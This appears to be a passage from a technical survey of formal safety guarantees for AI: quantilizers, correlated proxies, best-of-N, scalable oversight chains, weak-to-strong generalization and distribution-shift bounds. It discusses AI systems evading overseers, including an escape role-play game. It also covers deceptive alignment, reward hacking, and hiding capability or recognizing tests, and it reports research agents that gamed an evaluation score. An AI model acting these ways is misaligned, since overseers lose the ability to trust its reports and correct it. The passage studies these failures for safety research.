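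The quantilizer gives the actions with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows, so no policy with the same cap has a higher average proxy reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. If another policy made a single action 200 times as likely, and all of the hidden cost came from that action, the average cost would rise 200-fold.

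Weaker limits allow much more harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base policy. Suppose the base policy's catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁹, and a developer knows only one of these two divergences for a policy.

| What the developer knows | Highest possible catastrophe rate |
|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 100 | 0.0000001 |
| χ² divergence at most 99 | 0.0003 |
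| KL divergence at most 4.6 nats | 0.25 |

The cap's guarantee also holds when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier catastrophic Goodhart example, where errors above v had probability v⁻³, a policy could add 1,000 to its average error with a KL divergence of only 0.034 nats. Under a cap of 100, the average error can't exceed 7, even though the policy's KL divergence can be over a hundred times larger. The cap's guarantee requires only a finite average error, while the χ² bound requires a finite variance and the square-root-of-KL bound requires a light tail.

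Best-of-N sampling also has a cap, equal to N, because it can return an answer only if at least one of the N draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's base probability. A quantilizer with the same cap selects slightly better. At q = 0.01, its answer scores higher on the proxy than a random answer from the base policy 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100.

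### One action or a whole plan

The guarantee for a single action weakens quickly as a system takes more actions. Ten successive choices, each with q = 0.01, can make a particular sequence of actions 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as likely. With a base rate of 10⁻⁹, the upper bound on the probability becomes 10¹¹, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

Quantilizing each choice separately is dangerous when a catastrophe needs a combination of steps. If a single action can cause the catastrophe, and the base policy takes such an action with probability at most 10⁻⁹ in every situation the system reaches, then ten choices from the top 1% carry a total risk of at most 10⁻⁶. But suppose a catastrophe takes ten steps in a row, and the base policy takes each one time in eight, so no single step looks unusual. The base policy completes the sequence about once in a billion attempts. If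 those steps score highest on the proxy, they fill the top 1% at every choice, and the quantilizer completes the sequence every time.

The remedy is to quantilize whole plans. The system ranks complete ten-step plans by total proxy reward and picks at random from the top 1%, so the density ratio of any plan is at most 100 and the catastrophe rate is at most 10⁻⁷. This reduces performance somewhat. If each step's proxy reward is an independent Gaussian, choosing each step from its top 1% gains a total of 26.7 standard deviations of one step's reward, while quantilizing the whole plan gains 8.4. Choosing each step from its top 63% would give the same guarantee but gain only 6.0.

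Listing every plan quickly becomes impossible as plans get longer. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that some problems can be solved without such a list. It considers a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and assumes that the hidden cost is a penalty term in the reward. The best policy can then choose each action based on the current state alone, and an algorithm finds that policy in polynomial time. The result covers environments with a finite number of states, and the algorithm needs a description of the environment, which nobody has for an agent that browses the web or writes software.

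### Correlated proxies over visited states

Unlike a cap, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues uses what developers know about the proxy. It also handles long sequences of actions by measuring how far the policy has changed the situations it gets into. They do this with the occupancy measure, the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is the average of the reward over its occupancy measure.

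The theorem makes the following assumptions.

- The environment is an MDP, and the proxy reward r and the true utility U each depend only on the current state and action.
- Over the states and actions that the base policy visits, r and U have a correlation ρ greater than zero.
- The new policy π never visits a combination of state and action that the base policy π₀ never visits.

The earlier lower bound on the gain in true utility, (1/ρ) (Δr − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)), then holds for long sequences of actions too, with χ² now the divergence between the two occupancy measures. As before, Δr is the gain in proxy reward, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the proxy minus ρ times the utility has variance 1 − ρ², and the inequality limits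 how far a change of policy can shift the average of this difference.

If a developer knows ρ and raises the bound above zero, true utility must have risen. But the bound is conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the gain it guarantees is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ². With a correlation of 0.6, that factor is one third, so guaranteeing a gain of one standard deviation requires a χ² divergence of at least 9.

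Sometimes the bound can't certify any gain. For a single prompt, a weak enough tilt by a correlated proxy always helps, but this doesn't carry over to every MDP. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. In their construction for correlations up to a half, most of the proxy's variation comes from the starting state, which no policy can change. Chatbots can't choose their prompts either, so a correlation measured across many prompts may be little help in choosing between answers.

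The experiments compared this penalty with the usual one, a KL penalty on the choice of action in each state. In the traffic simulation, where unrestrained optimization had blocked the on-ramps, the usual penalty did nearly as well, with a true reward of −1,330 against −1,150. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs in the other four environments.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
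|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The pandemic proxy left out the political harm of some decisions, and the insulin proxy gave the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In both simulations the usual penalty prevented disaster but improved little or not at all on the base policy. The χ² penalty achieved most of the available improvement in insulin dosing but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic. A KL penalty on visited states did best in the pandemic simulation, at −10.24, so what is compared may matter more than which divergence is used. For the chatbot, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states because each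 answer is a single action.

These figures overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because they are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't have picked. The algorithm also estimates χ² with a second neural network, so the theorem's guarantee holds only as far as that estimate is accurate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy and uses robust optimization, which in general means choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome.

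### Capped language models

Since best-of-N is already a capped policy, much of the recent work on language models concerns how large its cap should be. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy. The bound has one term that shrinks as N grows, because more draws are likelier to include a good answer, and another that grows as √(Nε²), where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the base policy's answers. The second term follows from the cap, because squared error is never negative and so best-of-N can multiply its average by at most N. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the proxy is typically off by 0.05 on the base policy's answers, it could be off by 0.5 on the answers that best-of-100 selects. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case performance does deteriorate at about this rate.

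The paper instead proposes a method with a χ² penalty. It multiplies the base probability of an answer with reward r by (r − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. Because the multiplier grows linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as in tilting, it never exceeds roughly the largest reward divided by β. In the paper's tests on grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of the new method levelled off.

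Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than this method in practice. They measure success by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the selected answer to one from the base policy. They find that a quantilizer with q = 1/M maximizes proxy reward when a policy is penalized only for the part of its density ratio above M. The quantilizer draws N answers and picks one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. Its density ratio stays at or below M however large N becomes, whereas the density ratio of best-of-N keeps growing.

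Up to constants, the quantilizer's win rate falls short of the comparison policy's by at most Mε + 1/N, where M is the cap and ε is the share of ordinary answer pairs that the proxy misranks, plus a term for any part of the comparison policy that exceeds the cap. If the proxy misranks one pair in a hundred, the bound is already vacuous at a cap of 100. Sriraman and Block prove that no other way of choosing among samples can do much better in the worst case, but they still expect developers who can tune N to prefer plain best-of-N.

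A policy with a high win rate can still be unsafe, because a disastrous answer counts as one lost comparison, just as a dull one does. The cap limits how often disastrous answers occur, but that limit is proportional to how often the base policy produces them.

### What the base policy has to supply

Someone must therefore know how harmful the base policy is. A developer would need about three billion harmless samples to be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is below 10⁻⁹. A million harmless samples would support only a bound of about three in a million, and selection with q = 0.01 raises that bound to about three in ten thousand. Estimating the probability of rare events from a network's weights could avoid the need for so many samples, but the Alignment Research Center's methods so far work best on random networks. Even three billion samples may not be enough if the base policy can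 recognize a test.

The developer also cannot use a net cost, in which unmeasured benefits offset unmeasured harms. Suppose that 99% of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden cost of 100. The average hidden cost is then 0.01, so carelessly applying the bound with q = 0.01 would give an average of at most 1 for the quantilizer. But the top 1% of actions by proxy reward may consist entirely of the harmful ones, with an average cost of 100. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a corrected guarantee. If the hidden benefit never exceeds c and the base policy's average hidden cost is k, the quantilizer's average is at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q, which is 100 here. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only imitating the base policy has any guarantee.

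Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base policy. The quantilizers all did better than a system that maximized the proxy. In the hopping task, the maximizer was rewarded for leaning forward, and it fell over instead of hopping. Results against plain imitation were mixed. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving up a hill and at pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may partly explain the worse results. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes from theory that quantilizing beats imitation when some fairly common actions do much better than the average.

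For a language model, the obvious base policy is the model itself. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting it to write as a good and capable person would, then choosing among its answers. But heavy selection, the post argues, favours less and less typical authors, possibly including a deceptive AI imitating such a person. It concludes that quantilizers add little, since any extra power comes with extra danger. One reply argues that a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than other ways of optimizing, not safer than its own base policy. That seems right, but the same reply also describes an unsafe base policy as a more serious problem than the trade-off between power and safety.

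### The price in usefulness

A cap limits good behaviour as much as bad behaviour. In a Gaussian model of reward, *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that no method of choosing among N answers can gain more than √(2 log N) standard deviations, while the cap on harm rises in proportion to N. Quantilizers have the same poor trade-off between reward and the cap on harm. The table again assumes a base catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹.

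| q | Gain in proxy reward (standard deviations) | Limit on the catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | 10⁻³ |

The guarantee also weakens when the base policy rarely succeeds at the task. If it succeeds with probability s, reliable success needs a cap of about 1/s, and the limit on the catastrophe rate becomes the base rate divided by s. If the base policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the limit is 10⁻⁶, which may be acceptable. If the task is a discovery it would make once in a billion attempts, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks at which the base policy already succeeds far more often than it causes catastrophes.

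Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and does not expect the added safety to justify the restriction. It instead favors myopic training with approval, in which training ignores consequences beyond a short horizon and an overseer rewards steps that look sensible in themselves. A coding agent trained this way gains nothing from writing weak tests now so that it can pass them later. Researchers have tested this method with language-model agents, unlike most other methods of limited optimization.

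DeepMind's verdict on quantilizers is a forecast, and DeepMind offers no measurements to support it. Developers willingly use capped selection when the cap is moderate, as they do with best-of-N. The forecast is more convincing for agents trained by reinforcement learning to do things their base policy almost never did, since any cap that permits the new skill is too large to guarantee much.

Choosing from the top 1% also takes more computation, since every answer requires at least a hundred samples. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a second model on the selected answers, which would then need only one sample. But the second model would have no exact cap on how much more likely a behaviour can become, since it may generalize to behaviour that was vanishingly rare in the base policy. In a discussion at Forethought, a research organization, one participant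 says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Repeating the process also multiplies the increases, so ten rounds of selecting the top 1% and retraining allow a behaviour to become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it was under the original base policy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as a developer turns it, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It also says that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. MIRI answers that handing control to a maximizer is itself an action, so a quantilizer will tend to avoid it if the base policy hardly ever does it. This is less reassuring if the base policy imitates machine-learning engineers, because building optimizers is part of their job.

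### The cap against the five tests

As with optimization pressure, the reference point is the base policy, at M = 1. For the guarantee to be useful, the product of the cap M and the base policy's cost must be small. This can hold even at M = 100, although the natural small parameter is M − 1, the largest fraction by which the average of any hidden cost can rise.

The developer of a quantilizer or best-of-N sampler sets the cap on the density ratio and so knows it exactly. Sampling cannot establish the largest density ratio of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because the answer with that ratio may never appear in the sample. In both cases, the base policy's cost is hard to measure.

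The bound on harm is complete, and better than anything available for QED or for trained networks, but it does not predict how much true utility the selection will add.

A useful system can stay within a moderate cap on selection if its base policy is already competent, as with a chatbot that picks the best of several drafts. Agents that get their abilities from long reinforcement learning probably exceed such a cap. As systems improve, the developer can hold the cap fixed, but the other factor in the product, the base policy's own risk, may rise because a more capable policy may be able to cause catastrophes that a weaker one could not. For longer tasks, the developer has to choose between capping selection over whole plans, which makes selection much weaker, and capping it at each step, where the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful.

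## The capability gap between overseer and system

Every guarantee so far depends on someone being able to judge what a system does, either to estimate the base policy's harm or to measure true utility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that such judgements will get harder as the capability gap between a system and its overseer widens, and so proposes using AI systems to help with oversight.

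Bootstrapping is meant to keep the gap between overseer and system small at every step. People oversee a system slightly more capable than they are, and once they trust it, it helps them oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the appeal is that if weak systems can reliably bootstrap stronger ones, nobody has to supervise superhuman systems with human judgement alone. The small parameter would be δ, the capability gap at each step, which is zero when overseer and system are equally capable.

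The plan works only if small steps are available. Google DeepMind assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump if computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption doesn't limit how quickly the steps follow one another. Another way to take a step is amplification, which means running a trusted system faster or combining many copies of it. *Safety Cases* (2024) cautions that amplification probably preserves safety only up to a point.

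### How failures add up

Smaller steps also mean more steps, and each one can fail. Suppose n equal steps of size δ = D/n cover a total gap of D points on some scale of ability. If each step fails independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np) when p is small. The effect of taking smaller steps therefore depends on how quickly p falls as δ shrinks.

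- If p = aδ, then np = aD, and the number of steps makes almost no difference.
- If p = cδ², then np = cD²/n, so more steps bring success as close to certainty as desired.
- If p = p₀ + cδ², where p₀ is a minimum failure rate, then np = np₀ + cD²/n. This is smallest at n = D√(c/p₀), and any further steps do harm.

The table shows the chance of covering a gap of 400 points, using made-up failure rates.

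| Steps | Size of each step | p = 0.001δ | p = 10⁻⁵δ² | p = 0.01 + 10⁻⁵δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 36% | 35% |
| 4 | 100 | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| 12 | 33 | 67% | 87% | 77% |
| 40 | 10 | 67% | 96% | 64% |
| 400 | 1 | 67% | 99.6% | 2% |

With a minimum failure rate p₀ of 1% per step, the best chain across a 400-point gap has about a dozen steps and still fails almost a quarter of the time. The best step size is √(p₀/c), here about 32 points, regardless of the total gap. A larger gap therefore needs more steps of the same size, and the chance of success falls exponentially, to 60% over 800 points and 8% over 4,000. Covering 400 points with 99% reliability would require a minimum failure rate of about one in 63,000 and about 320 steps.

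There is a mathematical reason to hope that the failure probability scales as δ² when the capability gap δ is small. Suppose the probability is exactly zero between equals and varies smoothly as the overseer goes from slightly more able than the system to slightly less. Its graph must then be flat at δ = 0, because a sloping line would dip below zero on one side and a probability can't be negative. The first-order term therefore vanishes, and the lowest order that can appear is δ². The argument fails if oversight between equals is imperfect.

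Whether the steps fail independently also matters. If there is a 5% chance that all the overseers in the chain share a blind spot and that some system exploits it, adding steps cannot raise the chance of success above 95%.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how failure depends on the gap. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it, and rate both with Elo scores, as in chess. If the evader's score is Δ points higher, the overseer wins with probability

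1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)).

A player 400 points ahead therefore wins ten games out of eleven.

Every model gets one score as an overseer and another as an evader. Engels and colleagues relate both to general capability, which they measure by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume each relation is piecewise linear. The score is flat below the minimum ability needed to play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again when extra ability no longer helps. Tic-tac-toe has this upper plateau because two perfect players always draw. If the overseers' line is steeper than the evaders', oversight gets easier as both improve.

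One study tested up to 14 models in four games between an overseer and an evader: a party game in which players look for a hidden opponent, a debate in front of a judge, a search for flaws that another model has planted in a program, and a role-play about an AI trying to escape its developer. In the debate and the escape game, more capable overseers did better, but greater capability did not help evaders. In the party game, both sides improved with capability, but overseers improved faster. In the search for flaws, evaders improved much faster than overseers, mainly because more capable models more often produced flaws that worked. The working flaws were no harder to spot.

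"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" models nested scalable oversight, a chain in which each system, once trusted, oversees the next. The chain's success rate is the product of the overseers' chances of winning at each step, with the number of steps chosen to maximize that product. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, the success rates are 51.7% for the debate, 13.5% for the party game, 10.0% for the search for flaws and 9.4% for the escape game. Even the debate figure is poor, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

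These percentages are extrapolations that assume the fitted lines continue beyond the gaps tested. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no game had a gap of more than 274 points. The models also date from April 2025 or earlier, and they misbehaved only because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and acknowledge that errors could compound, or partly cancel, if real steps depend on one another.

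### Why a gap of zero is not solved

In an Elo model, two players with equal scores each win half their games. If overseers and evaders of equal general capability also have equal game scores, an oversight step fails half the time even with no capability gap. Dividing the gap between overseer and system into n tiny steps then gives a success rate near 2⁻ⁿ. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case.

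Some games favour the overseer even when both sides are equally capable. Suppose this advantage is the same at every level of capability, and each point of general capability adds one point of ability in the game for both sides. The formula then gives the following success rates for a total gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's advantage over an equal | Failure rate between equals | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
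|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 points | 1% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

This is the case with a minimum failure rate, which is the rate between equals. As the advantage grows, the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so even the best steps are not especially small. The chance that the whole chain fails is roughly 2.7 × D/174 times the failure rate between equals. If overseers lose to their equals once in a thousand games, the chain fails about 0.6% of the time over 400 points and 6% over 4,000.

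The failure rate when overseer and system are equally capable therefore needs to be small, and dividing the gap more finely does not reduce it. Overseers could gain an advantage from more time, many copies working together, or access to the system's internal workings. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes about another 400 Elo points of advantage. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the overseer is favoured at equal capability and gains more from extra capability than the evader does. The debate meets the second condition, but in the search for flaws the evader gains more.

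### What a strong student learns from a weak teacher

A separate line of theory asks what happens when a weak model trains a strong one. OpenAI researchers found in 2023 that GPT-4, trained on labels produced by the much weaker GPT-2, made fewer mistakes than GPT-2, although more than it would have made after training on correct labels. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain it with a theorem:

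student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

Error here is the average squared difference from the truth, and disagreement is the average squared difference between the teacher and the trained student. The theorem makes three assumptions.

- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
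- The set contains the truth.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's labels, averaged over the whole data distribution.

The proof treats each function as a point and the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them. The teacher usually lies outside the student's set, and training moves the student to the point in that set nearest the teacher. From there, the directions to the teacher and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees apart, because otherwise a small move towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher. Pythagoras's theorem then implies that the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

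For example, suppose a teacher makes two uncorrelated kinds of error. The first adds 0.09 to its average squared error and the second adds 0.16, for a total of 0.25. The student's linear layer can reproduce only the first kind. The trained student copies that kind, so it has an error of 0.09 and disagrees with the teacher by 0.16.

The student improves only because it cannot copy its teacher exactly. A more flexible student that could reproduce both kinds of error would match every label and have the teacher's error of 0.25. In bootstrapping, where each student teaches the next, if every student can represent everything its teacher can, the second will copy the first exactly and the third will copy the second. Under the theorem's assumptions, small steps therefore gain nothing after the first.

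In real training, a student need not copy all of its teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a network that learns features, that a student can fit all of its teacher's correct labels and none of the wrong ones if training stops at the right moment. This is plausible when the errors are scattered, but a teacher's consistent bias may be as easy to learn as the truth. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, plain training on weak labels does not converge on the truth even with unlimited data.

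### Extensions of the theorem

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a finite sample and a student that can only come within a squared distance ε of the truth. This adds terms to the bound, one proportional to √ε and others proportional to the inverse fourth root of the sample size. Halving the sampling terms takes sixteen times as much data, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the disagreement is larger than the sum of the extra terms.

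In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that obey a version of Pythagoras's theorem. This covers classification if the student minimizes the KL divergence in the reverse of the usual direction. They also relax the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, which adds an error term that goes to zero as k grows.

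*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times √d, where d is the disagreement between student and teacher, measured by KL divergence. Training on the teacher's labels reduces d, which limits how much better or worse than the teacher the student can be. This resembles Mroueh's bound on how far optimization can change true utility. The disagreement is a small parameter here, and the teacher is the reference point, but a student close to a flawed teacher has most of the teacher's flaws.

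The most complete result so far is an exact formula in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026). In the basic case, in which the student finds the best match within a linear space of functions, the student's improvement over its teacher equals the part of the teacher's error that the student can't represent, minus the part of the truth that it can't represent. The second part is zero under Charikar and colleagues' assumptions, but when it isn't, the student can be worse than its teacher. Li and Cai describe two situations with the same teacher's answers, student's answers and unlabelled data, and the disagreement is 1 in both. The student's error is lower than the teacher's in the first (8.25 against 11.25) and higher in the second (4.25 against 3.25).

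Disagreement therefore can't prove an improvement unless we already know the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai show that correct labels can settle the matter, and that the number needed doesn't have to grow with the size of the student's representation. But for tasks beyond the overseers' abilities, even a few correct labels may be hard to get.

### Chains in practice

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested small steps with chess puzzles. They started from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained a series of larger models, each on the labels of the one before, ending with a model of 14 billion. The small steps hardly helped, since the last model solved 39.1% of the test puzzles, compared with 38.1% when it was trained directly on the smallest model's labels.

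Teaching through a chain of models helped more when a filter removed doubtful labels. The filter was a small network that read the teacher's internal activations and predicted whether each label was correct. With it, direct teaching reached 44.1% and the chain reached 48.2%, compared with 40.0% from training on the same number of official solutions. The filtered labels did better partly because the filter favoured easier puzzles and because some moves that the dataset marked as wrong were in fact strong. But training the filter required puzzles with known answers, which an overseer of superhuman systems might not have.

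In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents based on its Claude models research weak-to-strong training. The measure was the share of the gap recovered, which is 0% if the student only matches its teacher and 100% if it reaches its own full capability. Two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days, using methods from earlier work. The Claude agents raised this to 97% after five more days, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion.

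The result shows how much performance a weak teacher can draw out of a strong student on one dataset, but it doesn't transfer easily. The Decoder reports that the gain vanished in production. The agents also had a server that evaluated their attempts, and Anthropic says they sometimes gamed the score in ways nobody had anticipated. Anthropic still argues that a general solution would make bootstrapping possible on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade.

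### Average error and deliberate misbehaviour

The weak-to-strong theorems bound average error. If the answers are yes or no, an average squared error of 0.09 means that 9% of them are wrong, and the theorems don't restrict which 9%. A disastrous mistake on one input in a million adds only a millionth to the student's average error. The average also covers only inputs like those in training.

The theorems also do not model a student with aims of its own. They assume that training finds the best match to the teacher's labels and that the student then keeps using the same function. A deceptively aligned system could satisfy the bound on every training input and still misbehave once deployed. The games of Engels and colleagues include an opponent, but they yield fitted curves rather than bounds.

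In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained larger student models on smaller teacher models' judgements about which answers were harmless, then added a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness. Of the cases the student got wrong only after the conflict was added, they measured the share in which the student had the relevant knowledge and the teacher lacked it. In their first set of experiments, this share was around 20% or more for every pair of models and above 50% for some. It rose with the capability gap. Putting an intermediate model between teacher and student only partly reduced the share.

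Yang and colleagues call this deception, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. A wider gap leaves more cases that only the student understands, so more errors would fall there by chance. They reply that the share of errors rose faster than the number of such cases, but this could have other causes, such as a lack of reliable training labels for those cases. Intended or not, these are the errors a weak overseer is least likely to notice, and a low average error can hide them.

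### The gap as a small parameter

The capability gap does worst on the first of the five tests for a small parameter, because oversight is unsolved even when the overseer and system are equally capable. People don't reliably catch deception by others of similar ability, and in the Elo model an overseer may fail half the time against a system of equal ability. In the weak-to-strong theorems, the solved case is a student identical to its teacher, and that student is safe only if the teacher is safe.

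Developers can roughly measure the gap between two existing models by comparing their scores, but a single score may not capture the abilities that matter. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) finds no detectable relation between the general capability of nine overseer models and how far each fell short of the best possible monitoring, although with so few models only a strong relation would have been detectable. A system might also hide some of its ability, which would make a large gap look small.

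Nobody has shown that the failure rate of real oversight falls as δ², or even that it falls to zero. The theorems bound the student's average error only if the student can represent the truth, or nearly so. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a different kind of formal guarantee, for agents already in use. It relies on conformal methods, which set a threshold using past cases and generally need future cases to resemble them.

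The capability gap may well be small for useful systems, since a developer can use each generation of models to check the next. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, so there is little evidence about how often such checks fail in practice.

As systems improve, the total gap between them and people grows, because human ability hardly changes. Each step can stay small if progress is gradual, but the number of steps keeps rising, and one failure can corrupt every later overseer. Engels and colleagues suggest describing this risk by a half-life. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failing irreversibly, the chance of still being in control falls to about half after 69 rounds.

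## Distance from the training distribution

Developers train and test an AI system on one collection of inputs, and people use it on another. If both had the same distribution and the same right answers, the error rate that developers measured would also be the error rate in use. The difference between the two distributions, called distribution shift, is therefore a natural candidate for a small parameter. Learning theorists have a theorem about it that appears to be the kind of result alignment researchers need.

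### A bound on the error in use

Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed the theorem between 2007 and 2010 for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to carry out a request or refuse it. Let H be the class of rules that training could produce. For any rule h in H,

error in use ≤ error in training + D/2 + λ.

The error in training is h's average error over the whole training distribution, which developers can estimate from examples with known answers. The discrepancy, D, is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on inputs in use. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of training error and error in use that any single rule in H achieves.

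The proof, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sketches, compares h with that best rule, h*.

1. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So h's error in use is at most h*'s error in use plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of D, their rate of disagreement in use is at most D/2 higher than in training.
3. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors.
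4. Adding these up gives h's training error, D/2 and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

If the training error is 1%, D/2 is 0.05 and λ is 2%, for example, the error in use is at most 8%.

Developers can estimate D without knowing any right answers, using a method described in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020). They mix equal numbers of inputs from training and from use, then look for the classifier that best tells the two apart, considering only classifiers that mark where two rules in H disagree. If the best one is right a fraction a of the time, D/2 equals 2a − 1. The table continues the example with a training error of 1% and a λ of 2%.

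| Accuracy of the best classifier | D/2 | Upper bound on error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 3% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 13% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 23% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 53% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 83% |
| 100% | 1 | No information |

Random guessing is wrong half the time, so the bound is already useless when the classifier is right 75% of the time.

The estimate also requires a lot of data. For a finite sample, the guarantee adds an allowance that depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is a million, which is small for a modern neural network, bringing the allowance below 0.1 requires about 80 billion inputs from each distribution.

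Like the weak-to-strong theorems, the bound limits only how often errors happen, not how bad they are.

Redko and colleagues also describe a bound by Yishay Mansour and colleagues that multiplies the training error instead of adding to it. In one simple case, where the right answers are the same in both settings, the error in use is at most

√(error in training × (1 + χ²)),

where χ² is the divergence of the distribution in use from the training distribution. With a training error of 1% and a χ² of 3, this gives 20%. There is no λ, and a rule that is perfect in training stays perfect in use. But like a cap on selection, the bound depends on density ratios, and χ² is infinite if people use the system on inputs that could never have occurred in training.

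### What training data cannot reveal

Redko and colleagues call λ non-estimable because finding it requires correct answers for the inputs the model receives in use. Overseers don't have those answers for tasks beyond their abilities.

λ is not always small when the two distributions match. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with numbers as inputs.

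- In training, inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is yes above −1/2.
- In use, inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is yes below 3/2.

The rule "yes between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect in both settings, so λ is zero. A developer could make the distributions match by adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every input in use. Both sets of inputs would then spread evenly between 0 and 1, making D zero, but the right answer would be yes above 1/2 in training and yes below 1/2 in use. Any rule would be wrong in one setting wherever it was right in the other, so its two errors would sum to 1, and a rule that was perfect in training would always be wrong in use.

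Developers might do something similar to stop a system from treating tests differently, by training it to discard every internal clue to whether an input comes from a test. Domain-adversarial training, an established method, does this by training the system against a second network, which is trained to identify where each input came from. Discarding the clues is safe only if they don't affect which action is right. For example, an agent that cannot distinguish a practice database from a customer's may delete the wrong one.

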